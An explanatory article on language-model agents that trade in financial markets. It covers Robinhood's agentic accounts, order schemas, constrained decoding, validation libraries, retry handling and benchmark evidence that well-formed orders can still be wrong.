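# Safety and oversight of language-model agents that trade in financial markets

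## How a language model comes to place an order

A trading agent is a language model connected to market data and to an interface for placing orders. The model, such as one from OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude series, takes in text and generates more text. It has no account or direct connection to an exchange, so other software must treat its output as an instruction and pass it to a broker, the firm that holds a customer's account and sends orders to the market. In 2026 brokerages began offering such agents to ordinary customers, and some of these agents now trade without a person approving each order.

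The safety of a trading agent therefore depends on both the model and the checks between its text and the executed order. A model can misread an instruction, misplace a decimal point, or act on a stale price or a false headline. The checks can stop such a mistake before it reaches the market, but once the order executes, correcting the text does not undo the trade or any loss.

### Once round the loop

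*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into four parts: perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The results of each trade feed back into the next decision. In a simple example from *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US brokerage Robinhood, a user instructs an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day.

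A program calls the model, either on a timer or when the customer types a message. The model then gets prices by generating a tool call, a short piece of text that names a function and fills in its inputs. The program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, which documents an early version of the product, lists a tool that returns live quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 stocks at a time. If the stock closed at $50 yesterday and now stands at $48.50, it is down 3 per cent and the condition holds. An agent with broader instructions might also take in news reports or social-media posts.

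A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless the program stores it and feeds it back in, either as a plain log of past orders or as a searchable archive of earlier decisions. In this case the agent needs a record of whether it has already bought today. "Every time" is ambiguous in the customer's sentence and could mean once a day or once per check. If the price stays down, an agent that checks every ten minutes and keeps no record of its purchases could buy about forty times in a single trading day and spend $4,000. Other Robinhood tools return the account's holdings, past orders and available money from the broker's books, so the agent can work without its own notes if the model calls those tools and uses the results.

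The model then reasons by generating text that leads to a decision. The text may be one line or several pages. Some agents go straight from observation to action, while others review how earlier trades turned out or plan several steps ahead.

If the decision is to buy, the model generates another tool call, to the function that places an order. Robinhood offers a separate function that simulates the order first and returns any warnings. At $48.50 a share, $100 buys about 2.06 shares, so the agent may also need to check whether this stock trades in fractional shares.

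After the agent sends an order, the market may return a fill, which is the execution of all or part of the order at a definite price. The fill can come immediately, hours later, or never, so a careful agent checks the order's status before it updates its record and starts the loop again.

Many of the agents in the research literature have never had an order filled in a real market. Xia and colleagues include tests on past prices and in simulated markets alongside live trading, and in the first two, the researchers' assumptions determine how orders are filled. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues count as tests of full trading systems, 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and the same number specified how orders execute. Profits in studies that omit these details are hard to interpret, because they may come partly from trades that no real market would have offered on the assumed terms.

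### The vocabulary of an order

A *market order* is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best prices available. A *limit order* sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays open if nobody offers that price. The choice matters most where *liquidity* is low, meaning that traders can't easily buy or sell in quantity without moving the price.

Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares of a stock at $20.00, 400 at $20.10 and 300 at $20.50. The agent sees a quote of $20.00 and sends a market order for 1,000 shares. The order takes all three lots at an average of $20.19, about 1 per cent above the quote. A limit order at $20.10 would have bought 700 shares and left the order for the other 300 open. For an order of this size, the gap between the quote and the average price is usually negligible in a heavily traded stock. In a small company's shares or an obscure crypto token,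 it can exceed the agent's expected profit.

A *position* is what an account holds in one asset. A long position gains value when the asset's price rises. *Buying power* is the amount the account can still spend. It equals the account's cash plus anything the broker will lend, minus the amount committed to open orders. The broker calculates buying power and normally rejects an order that exceeds it, so this check already crudely limits what an agent can do.

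In a *short sale*, the trader borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. The buyer of a $20 share can lose at most $20, but a trader who sells it short loses $40 if the price rises to $60, and there is no limit to the possible loss. A faulty agent's short sales are therefore much riskier than its purchases.

A *stop-loss* is a standing order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It usually turns into a market order at that point, so the seller isn't guaranteed that price. If a stock closes at $19 and bad news overnight makes it open at $15, a stop-loss at $18 sells at around $15.

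### Written rules, forecasts and advice

Computers were placing orders long before language models could. A conventional trading algorithm follows rules written by a programmer, and the 2 per cent strategy takes only a few lines: if the price is at or below 98 per cent of yesterday's close, and the program has not bought today, buy $100. The programmer has to decide in advance whether the program can buy more than once a day. Written rules are often wrong too, but their errors are consistent, and anyone can read the code, run it over ten years of prices and see exactly which orders it would have placed.

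An agent works from the customer's sentence instead. That lets it respond to things the customer never mentioned, such as a report that the company has filed for bankruptcy. It also means the agent may interpret the sentence differently from one day to the next, and no one can list in advance all the orders it might place. Finder, a site that compares financial products, suggests that cautious investors may prefer a rules-based tool such as Composer, from the finance company SoFi, because it executes strategies the customer has already reviewed.

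Machine learning was used in trading before agents were, mostly for forecasting. The conventional models that Xia and colleagues describe output a predicted price or return, and a person or a further rule must turn the prediction into a trade. A chatbot that explains why a stock rose today also leaves the customer to place the order. The same version of Claude or GPT can be an adviser or an agent, depending on whether its tools include one that places orders.

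### Robinhood's agentic trading

Robinhood is the clearest example of a brokerage making trading agents available to ordinary investors. It has roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). In its launch statement of 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) invited customers to connect AI agents of their choice to the brokerage, initially to trade only stocks.

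The model connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents call outside services. The broker runs a server that publishes a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it takes. The customer adds the server's address to an AI platform such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok and logs in to authorise the link. The model can then generate calls to any tool on the list. Other firms, including eToro and Coinbase, offer similar connections. The broker decides which of its functions an agent can use, but it does not run the model, and Robinhood's disclosures state that the company does not control, supervise or monitor outside agents.

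The main safeguard in the design is a separate account. The customer opens a dedicated agentic account and moves money into it, and the agent can trade only there. If the agent only buys, and only with money in that account, the most it can lose is that money. The separate account does much less to protect information. Once connected, an outside agent can read the positions, balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The model's provider then receives this data under its own terms. Someone who tricks the agent could therefore get it to reveal information about accounts it cannot trade in.

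On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a second route, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the app and needs no outside software. The customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, gives it instructions in plain English and can limit how much it trades at a time. A planned feature, Loops, would let an agent repeat a standing instruction day and night. Robinhood still listed it as coming soon at the end of October.

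Agents on Robinhood do not always need human permission to trade, and approval works differently on the two routes. For agents inside the app, approval of each trade is on by default, but the customer can switch it off at any time. For outside agents, Finder reported in November that approvals were still rolling out and some customers did not yet have them. The launch statement said only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and the help pages warn that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. On either route, the terms make the customer responsible for the result.

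Agents could trade stocks first and options soon after, The Information reported in the summer. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price until a set date, and it can become worthless within days. By November agents could also trade crypto, according to Finder, but they could not trade futures, move crypto out of the account, or place orders that combine several options.

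Robinhood reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and Finder later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October earnings call that agentic accounts held over $250 million in total, according to the Chinese version of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is an average of roughly $1,200 to $1,700 per customer, and less than 0.1% of the assets on Robinhood's platform.

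Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That number is widely quoted, but in its own announcement Robinhood counted every use of its tools, including requests for a price. If every use were a trade, a single day's trades averaging about $53 each would account for the entire $1.6 billion since May. Agents evidently request information far more often than they trade.

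### Where a check can sit

A broker, a developer or the customer can check the $100 purchase at several points. Output validation checks whether the tool call in the model's text has the required form, with a real stock symbol and a number for the amount. An order for $10,000 instead of $100 would still pass. Stopping it takes a pre-trade limit, which is a rule outside the model, such as a cap on order size, that blocks an order before it reaches the market. Every proposed order must pass through the policy gate, the component that applies these limits.

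Even a small order can rest on a false price, a planted news story or a corrupted record of past trades, so there is also reason to check the agent's sources. These checks matter more as the number of sources grows. One of Robinhood's optional data feeds, for example, tracks social-media discussion of thousands of US stocks. An order based on accurate information is still a problem if the agent had no right to trade on that information, or if the order serves to mislead other traders. Detecting these problems usually requires examining why the agent traded, or a whole series of its orders.

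A person can approve the order before it goes out or watch the account afterwards. The same person may have a kill switch, which stops the agent from trading and can cancel its open orders. But when many agents sell at once, the market can fall a long way before anyone reacts. An automatic halt freezes an agent's orders after such a shock without waiting for the model, and the exchange can pause trading for everyone when a price moves too far too fast.

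## Output validation: turning model text into a well-formed order

Suppose a customer tells an agent to "buy $1,000 of XYZ" while XYZ trades at $50 a share. The right order is for 20 shares. A model can word that order in many ways, but a broker's interface accepts only one format, with each detail in its own labelled field. Output validation converts the model's text to that format, or rejects it if it doesn't fit.

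### What free text does to a parser

The crudest approach is to let the model answer in prose and have a parser, a program that extracts data from text, pick out the details of the order. Suppose the model generates "At $50 a share, $1,000 buys 20 shares of XYZ. I would buy now." A parser that takes the first number as the quantity orders 50 shares, for $2,500. One that takes the largest number orders 1,000 shares, for $50,000. Taking the number just before the word "shares" works here but fails on "twenty shares" or "a 20-share position". A parser can also get the direction of the trade wrong. "I wouldn't sell here, so buy 20 shares" contains both "sell" and "buy", so a parser that looks for "sell" first places a sell order.

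A developer can patch each of these failures only after seeing it, and the model may phrase the next order in a new way. Many of the failures also produce an ordinary-looking order instead of an error message, so the developer may discover them only from the account statement.

### A schema for the order

With structured output, the developer specifies the form in advance as a schema. Five fields are enough for the XYZ order.

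| Field | Type | Permitted values | XYZ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol | text | any stock on the agent's list | XYZ |
| side | text | buy, sell | buy |
| quantity | whole number | 1 or more | 20 |
| order_type | text | market, limit | limit |
| limit_price | number or empty | above 0 for a limit order, empty for a market order | 50.00 |

A model that follows the schema generates this:

```json
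{"symbol": "XYZ", "side": "buy", "quantity": 20, "order_type": "limit", "limit_price": 50.00}
```

The format is JSON, which represents named fields and their values as text that almost every programming language can read. Because the fields are named, the program can read the quantity directly instead of inferring which number it is.

The choice of fields affects how safe the agent is. The customer gave an amount in dollars, but this schema takes a number of shares, so the model has to divide 1,000 by 50 itself. If the schema had a dollar-amount field instead, ordinary code could do the division using the latest price.

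Asking a model for JSON is also weaker than asking for this schema. An output with a "stock" field and an "amount" of "about 20" is valid JSON, but no broker could execute it. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* distinguishes the company's older JSON mode, which ensures only valid JSON, from its newer feature, which holds the model to a particular schema.

### Constrained decoding

A prompt can specify the required format, but the model may still generate something else. Constrained decoding prevents this during generation. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, often at random in line with those probabilities. Constrained decoding limits the choice to tokens that keep the output within the schema.

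OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the software enforces the schema. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text the schema permits. After each token, it uses the grammar to find which tokens can come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The XYZ order must begin with an opening brace, and once the output reads `{"sym`, it can only continue with the rest of the word "symbol". The grammar therefore determines most of the characters in the order, and the model's probabilities matter mainly for values, such as the side or the number of shares.

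Once the software sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero, the rest add up to less than one, so it rescales them. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the new probability of a token *v* as *q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z* if the schema permits the token, and 0 if it doesn't. Here *p*(*v*) is the model's original probability for *v*, and *Z* is the total original probability of all the permitted tokens.

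Suppose the model is about to generate the value of "side" and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "buy", 0.1 to "sell" and 0.4 to a hedging word such as "perhaps". Then *Z* = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| buy | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| sell | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 |
| perhaps | 0.4 | 0 |

Constrained decoding is effective at enforcing format. In OpenAI's own 2024 tests with complicated schemas, a model it had trained to follow schemas matched them 93 per cent of the time without the constraint and 100 per cent with it. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40 per cent. A more specific grammar also helps. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared three methods on 100 instructions, each with its own schema and correct answer. For every model tested, a grammar built from the task's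 schema beat one that required only valid JSON, which beat unconstrained generation.

Agents usually place orders through tool calls, and the same technique works for those calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that limits Claude to inputs matching the tool's schema. In an example from Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers. With the setting on, Claude supplies the number 2, where it might otherwise supply the word "two" or the text "2".

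Constrained decoding takes extra time. When OpenAI launched its version, preparing a typical new schema took up to ten seconds on the first request, and a complicated one could take a minute. Later requests reused the result. An agent that uses a new schema for its first order of the day could trade on an old price. A test request before the market opens would avoid this. In *STAGE* (2026), which tested a small open Qwen model, the grammar made a single request take about 9 per cent longer, and the software could not express 6.2 per cent of the test schemas as grammars. A flat list of five fields is much simpler than the nested schemas that usually cause trouble.

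OpenAI names two cases in which the output can break the schema despite the constraint. The model may refuse a request as unsafe, with the refusal arriving in a separate field, or it may hit a length limit and stop partway. A cut-off order is more dangerous than a refusal. If generation stops after the first digit of the XYZ quantity, and a lenient parser closes the brackets and fills in the missing fields, the result is an order for 2 shares. The program should check why generation ended, which OpenAI reports with each response, before it reads anything else.

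OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, warned in 2024 that failures in structured-output modes are "rarer but more catastrophic". A confused model can get stuck in a loop, printing technically valid output. A schema for one order leaves little room for this, but if the schema accepts a list of orders of any length, the model could produce a long list of identical purchases.

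### Leaving room for no trade

In the worked example, the model assigned 40 per cent of its probability to a word that signalled doubt, and constrained decoding excluded that word. The finished order looks the same as if the model had given "buy" a probability of 0.99. Excluding the word also raised the chance of "sell", the opposite of what the customer asked for, from one in ten to one in six.

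When "buy" and "sell" are the only permitted values, every completed output is a trade. Developers can fix this by adding a value such as "hold" or "decline" and letting the quantity be empty when the model uses it. The software still discards "perhaps", and its 0.4 probability doesn't automatically move to "hold", which gets only the probability that the model assigns to that word. The prompt therefore has to explain when to use the new value. An agent that trades through tool calls can also decline by replying without calling the order tool, unless the developer requires a call every time. OpenAI's refusal field is for requests that the model treats as unsafe, which doesn't include an ill-advised purchase of 20 shares, so it can't replace a "hold" value.

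A developer who has access to the token probabilities could also record *Z*. If *Z* is close to 1, the constraint changed little. A *Z* of 0.6 at the "side" field means that without the constraint, the model would have generated a disallowed token 40% of the time, which is a good reason to hold the order back.

Even a schema that includes "hold" can bias the output towards trading, because the software masks one token at a time without looking ahead. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows this with a grammar that permits 17 strings of digits, of which only 00000 begins with 0. Suppose all 17 are equally likely under the model, and 0 and 1 have equal chances as the first digit. Each string should come up one time in 17, but 00000 comes up half the time, because the grammar forces the remaining digits once the software picks 0.

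The same thing can happen to an order. Suppose the model begins its answer with "buy" 60 per cent of the time and "hold" 40 per cent of the time, but nine times out of ten "buy" is the start of "buy only if it drops below $48". The complete answer is then an unconditional "buy" 6 per cent of the time and "hold" 40 per cent of the time. If the software kept those proportions, it would output "hold" 87 per cent of the time. If it masks token by token, it outputs "buy" 60 per cent of the time and cuts off any condition that would have followed.

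Field names can also affect the outcome. The model generates each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the context for the value. For this reason, *Schema-Key Wording* treats a field name as a kind of instruction, even when changing it leaves the number and types of fields the same. For example, "shares_to_buy" is more suggestive of a purchase than "quantity". The order of the fields matters too. OpenAI suggests giving the model a separate field for its reasoning, and in its example that field comes before the answer. Putting "reason" before "side" in an order schema means the model generates its analysis before it chooses whether to buy or sell, rather than justifying a choice it has already made.

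### Rules that the grammar leaves out

Constrained decoding can guarantee that the quantity is an integer, but that integer could still be −20 or 20,000. Many providers do not enforce ranges at this stage. AWS's *Structured output* lists minimum and maximum values among the features that Amazon's Bedrock service does not support, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists the same limitation for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers that they no longer need to validate and retry badly formatted output. That advice is fair for format, but a developer who drops all validation because of it loses every rule about size.

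A validator can apply those rules once the output is complete. Python developers commonly write one with Pydantic, a data-validation library. They define the order as a class that lists its fields and their types, and Pydantic either builds an order that fits the definition or raises an error. Pydantic's *Models* explains that a single error covers every fault the library finds.

Some of Pydantic's defaults are risky for orders. According to Pydantic's *Strict Mode*, the library normally converts a value to the right type when it can, so the text "20" becomes the number 20. That conversion is harmless, but the library also ignores any field it does not recognise. If the model adds a field called "condition" with the value "only if the price drops below $48", Pydantic discards it and passes an unconditional order. A missing field takes its default value if the developer set one, so an order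 with no type could silently become a market order. Pydantic's stated guarantee covers the types and constraints of the output, not of the input. For orders, it is safer to turn on strict mode, forbid extra fields, and set no defaults for fields that affect the trade.

The developer can then add custom rules. Pydantic's *Validators* groups these by how much of the data they examine. A field validator tests one value, such as whether the quantity is at least 1 or the symbol is on the agent's list. A model validator can compare fields, so it can reject a limit order with no limit price or a market order that has one. "Model" here means the whole class, not the language model.

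Pydantic also lets the program pass outside information to a validator for more useful checks. If the live price is $50 and the customer asked to spend $1,000, the validator can multiply the price by the quantity and compare the result with $1,000. An order for 20 shares comes to $1,000 and passes, while one for 200 comes to $10,000 and fails. The rule needs a small tolerance, since a ten-cent rise in the price would take 20 shares to $1,002. It checks only one order against one instruction, so the agent's total spending still needs a separate cap.

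A careless developer can undo much of this protection. A Pydantic validator can change a value as well as test it, and one of the library's own examples doubles a number without raising an error. Python skips `assert` statements when a program runs with a common optimisation setting, so a size check written that way may not run in production. Other code can also change an order after it has passed validation. By default, Pydantic does not recheck an order object it has already built, so passing it through a second time may not catch the change. The safest place for the check is immediately before the program sends the order.

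### What to do with a failed order

A program that detects a fault in a model's output must also handle it. Guardrails AI, an open-source package that wraps a validation step around calls to a model, has a setting on each validator for what happens on failure. Its ready-made validators include one that accepts only values from a list and one that checks whether a value falls within a range. Developers can also write their own, either as a short function or as a larger piece of code that calls another model, as Guardrails AI's *Custom validators* describes.

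If the allowed quantity for XYZ is 1 to 100 shares and the model outputs 200 because of a digit error, the actions listed in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lead to very different results.

| Action | What the package does | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| noop | logs the failure and returns the output unchanged | 200 shares, unless other code looks at the log or result |
| exception | raises an error | no order, provided the program stops there |
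| reask | sends the model the error and requests a new output | whatever the model generates next |
| fix | substitutes a value supplied by the validator | perhaps 100 shares |
| filter | removes the faulty field and returns the rest | an order with no quantity |
| refrain | returns nothing | no order, provided the program can handle an empty result |
| fix_reask | substitutes a value, tests again, and re-asks if that fails | usually the same as fix |

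The first row matters most because "noop" is the default. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a text fails its test, and the package returns it unchanged with a marker showing that validation failed. Guardrails AI's *Valid Range* (2024) gives the range validator the same default. A developer could install the validator, set the range correctly, and still send an out-of-range order for 200 shares if the program didn't check the marker.

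Silently repairing a cosmetic fault, such as changing "xyz" to "XYZ", is unlikely to hurt anyone, but repairing a quantity can leave the order wrong. Guardrails AI's documentation includes a fast-food order in which each item's quantity must be between 1 and 10, with "fix" as the action on failure. Whoever writes the validator chooses the replacement value, and a natural choice is the nearest permitted number. For the XYZ order, that would turn 200 shares into 100, for $5,000. The customer asked for $1,000, so the repaired order would be five times too large but would pass every later range check.

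Dropping the faulty field is hardly better. If a later program or the broker's interface treats an order without a limit price as a market order, dropping a bad price removes the customer's protection against paying too much.

When an order has a fault, the program should nearly always raise an error and send no order. The customer may miss a trade, but the agent can start again from the current price. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* similarly recommends, for software in general, that developers move from re-asks and fixes to errors as their uses become more complex. An error also lets the program respond according to the fault. For example, it can log a misspelt symbol and try again later, but alert the customer when the quantity is ten times too big.

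### The trouble with asking again

A re-ask can lose information, even though it seems more careful than a repair because the model gets to correct its own mistake. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial by the AI company Cohere and Guardrails AI, gives an example in which a model extracts data from a doctor's note about a rash on a patient's face and hair. The model gave the affected area as "Face & Head", but the schema permitted only one item from a list of four. The Guardrails package sent the answer back with a message that the value was not among the choices, and the model returned "Face", which left out the hair.

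The second answer passed validation but was less complete than the first, because the schema had no room for a rash in two places. The second prompt, as Cohere prints it, contains the rejected answer, the error message and the schema, but not the doctor's note, so the model was in effect working out which answer would pass. A trading agent could make the same mistake when a customer asks it to sell two stocks. If the validator rejects "XYZ and ABC" as a symbol, the model could return only "XYZ", and the account would keep the ABC shares that the customer wanted to sell.

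Re-asks also take time. Guardrails AI automatically repeats a call when the connection fails or the model returns the wrong structure, waiting longer after each attempt, up to 60 seconds. If XYZ rises from $50 to $52 in the meantime, $1,000 buys 19 whole shares instead of 20, and a limit order to buy at $50 will not fill unless the price falls back to that level. A re-ask that mentions only the faulty field does not prompt the model to update the others. If the program does supply fresh data, the model may return a different trade, possibly in the opposite direction. That could be reasonable, but it is a new decision and should go through every check from the beginning.

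Calculations that assume failures are independent make retries look more effective than they are. If 5 per cent of outputs fail validation and the program allows two retries, the calculated chance that all three attempts fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent. For an agent that generates 10,000 orders, that would reduce failures from 500 to about one. A starting rate of 5 per cent is realistic for models working from a prompt. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data into set schemas, and the 16 with the best overall scores produced valid output between 94 and 99 per cent of the time.

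Repeated attempts usually share a model, most of a prompt, and often the cause of the failure. If the customer names a stock that isn't on the permitted list, the third attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Some developers also set the software to always pick the most probable token, so an identical prompt tends to produce an identical mistake.

Even a few orders that can never pass validation make the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose 1 per cent of orders can never pass, and the other 99 per cent fail at random about 4 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate on the first attempt is still 5 per cent. After two retries it is just over 1 per cent, about 80 times the figure that independence would give. The orders that can never pass are also the most likely to have something wrong with the instruction or the schema, so after three failures the system should refer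 the order to a person instead of trying again. The calculation also leaves out outputs that pass validation but are wrong, and every retry gives the model another chance to produce one.

### Checks on the broker's side

All the validators described so far run in the agent's own program, so they check only orders that pass through it. An outside agent that a customer connects to a broker may have no validator. A check on the server that receives the tool call covers every agent that uses the tool, including outside agents.

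*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) tested this approach on a related task, in which a model designs whole trading strategies. The model builds a strategy piece by piece through tool calls instead of writing code. One call might add a measure of how much a stock has risen over the past year. The server immediately checks that the names in each call exist, that the parameters are in range, and that any earlier piece the call refers to exists. If a check fails, the server returns an error that identifies the fault, and the model can correct that call before continuing.

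In a 60-round run where the model wrote each strategy as JSON with no checks along the way, the system rejected all 60 for invalid names or parameters. With tools that checked the work along the way, 99 of 100 strategies from GPT-4.1 were valid, and 80 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5. The tools also gave the model the exact parameters for each piece, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of better instructions. Gencay ran the strategies on past prices and placed no live orders, which makes correcting a tool call much less risky than it would be in a moving market. For the final audit, Gencay chose the stricter policy of rejecting a faulty plan without trying to repair it.

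Gencay points out that constrained decoding cannot check anything that depends on the system's current state. For the XYZ order, that includes whether the account has $1,000 to spend, whether the stock is open for trading, and how old the price is. The broker has the original information, though the agent's program may hold copies.

The server can also make some requests impossible. Gencay's system contains measures that use future prices, which would inflate a strategy's results in a test on old data. The server leaves these measures out of the list it offers the model and checks each call against that list, so the model cannot use them whatever it generates. A broker can likewise offer an order tool with no way to trade options. To block short sales, the server has to compare the order's quantity with the account's holdings. Even if the only permitted sides are "buy" and "sell", selling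 20 shares of XYZ from an account that holds none is a short sale.

Some errors occur after an order has been placed. If the connection drops after the broker accepts the XYZ order but before the reply arrives, the agent's program records a failure, and a simple retry buys another 20 shares. The usual protection is an order number that the program creates once and sends with every attempt. When the server receives the same number again, it can return the result of the first order without placing a second.

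## What a valid format does not guarantee

An order can fit the schema and still be wrong. A program can check the format from the output alone, but checking the values also requires knowing what the customer asked for and current market conditions.

### How often valid output is wrong

In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, most models produced valid output well over 90 per cent of the time, but the values were right less often. Each model received a question, a schema to fill in and the text from one of 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents or 115 meetings. The best model for each type of source got 83.0 per cent of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2 per cent on the scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on the meetings. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97 per cent of the time, but fewer than half of its answers were right in every field.

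The scoring was harsh, giving no credit for "United States" where the expected answer was "American" and marking correct items wrong if they were in a different order. But some errors were misreadings. One model, for example, gave a product's target age group as 25 to 35 when the correct answer was 15 to 35. In a test of three models on the meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema during generation changed the share of right values only slightly, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Agents that trade on earnings calls read similar transcripts.

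Constrained decoding can fix some errors but not others, depending on the cause. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five models on 14 tasks with and without the constraint. The models were small enough for consumer hardware, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their output fitted the schema on 79 to 100 per cent of tasks without the constraint and on all tasks with it. The constraint also improved some content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", but generated correct numbers under the constraint.

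The constraint did not help when a model missed part of the task. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model called only the search in every condition, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. Another model made both calls under the constraint and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, a single failure changes a model's validity rate by 7 points, so the kinds of error are more informative than the percentages.

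Forcing a small model's output to fit a schema can also introduce errors. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 problems in five output modes, for 15,000 answers in all. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5 per cent of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7 per cent contained the right answer. With constrained decoding, 100 per cent fitted the schema, but 11.0 per cent contained the right answer.

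Many of the right answers lost in this way had been in broken JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent. If a trading agent behaved the same way, about four in ten of all its requests would produce a wrong order instead of an error message.

Ray then had one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar bookings, either by requesting JSON in the prompt or by having the decoder enforce the schema. Every output fitted the schema either way, but 91.5 per cent of bookings were correct with the prompt and only 48.0 per cent with the enforced schema. Of the 104 wrong bookings under enforcement, 102 had only the length of the meeting wrong. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. The schema defined the length as a whole number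 of at least 1, as the XYZ schema defines the number of shares.

Enforcing a schema can gain nothing if a model's format is already valid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model picks the right function and inputs. Without an enforced schema, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time, but only about 55 per cent of the calls were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, it raised valid calls from 84.5 to 100 per cent and correct calls from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent. Over 200 outputs, that is 31 more valid calls but only 11 more correct ones.

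Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5 per cent of the time, and Mistral-7B did so only 46.0 per cent of the time. Mistral would be a poor choice for a trading agent that should do nothing most of the time, even though its calls were about as accurate as Llama's on ordinary requests.

*Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o, turned everyday instructions into JSON orders. The models produced the JSON 87.5 to 98.3 per cent of the time, but a complete and accurate order only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Many of the instructions deliberately left out details, and stronger models have since replaced all five, so the low figure is a poor guide to how a current model would handle a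 clear order. One error could still be expensive. A model asked to sell 200 shares of Tencent at $500 labelled the order a market order, so the $500 minimum would not apply.

### Whether forcing a format lowers reasoning quality

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made widely known the idea that requiring a strict output format can worsen a model's reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76 per cent in free text and 49 per cent when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, a strict format often did no harm and sometimes helped. Part of the loss on reasoning tasks came from the order of the fields. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

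In *Say What You Mean*, published by the company .txt in November 2024, Kurt replied that the prompts were not comparable. One prompt for structured output told the model to use a tool but neither described the tool nor mentioned JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with structured output than without it on all three reasoning tasks, including 78 against 77 per cent on the maths problems. The company works on structured generation and had a stake in the result, but the fault in the prompt is obvious from its wording.

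Later tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. On the reasoning tasks, all six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost an average of 1 to 7 points of accuracy when the prompt asked for a format and 2 to 9 when the decoder also enforced it. The three most recent of the four commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format.

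Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent on hard competition maths with or without JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent with JSON. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit, because Fan's format required several long fields. Those fields may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model. A stronger model can still lose accuracy on a task near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, though this was a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

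Forcing a format often lowers accuracy in a model with a few billion parameters, but has little or no effect on the accuracy of a large commercial model doing an easy task, such as dividing $1,000 by $50. Deciding whether XYZ is worth buying may not be an easy task for the large model.

Researchers disagree about where the loss comes from. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the prompt that asks for the format, which lowered open-weight models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for the decoder that enforces it. Verma found the reverse on grade-school maths. Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 3.4 points and raised them for two of the three models, while enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it is best to test the model and schema that the agent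 will use, with the constraint on and off.

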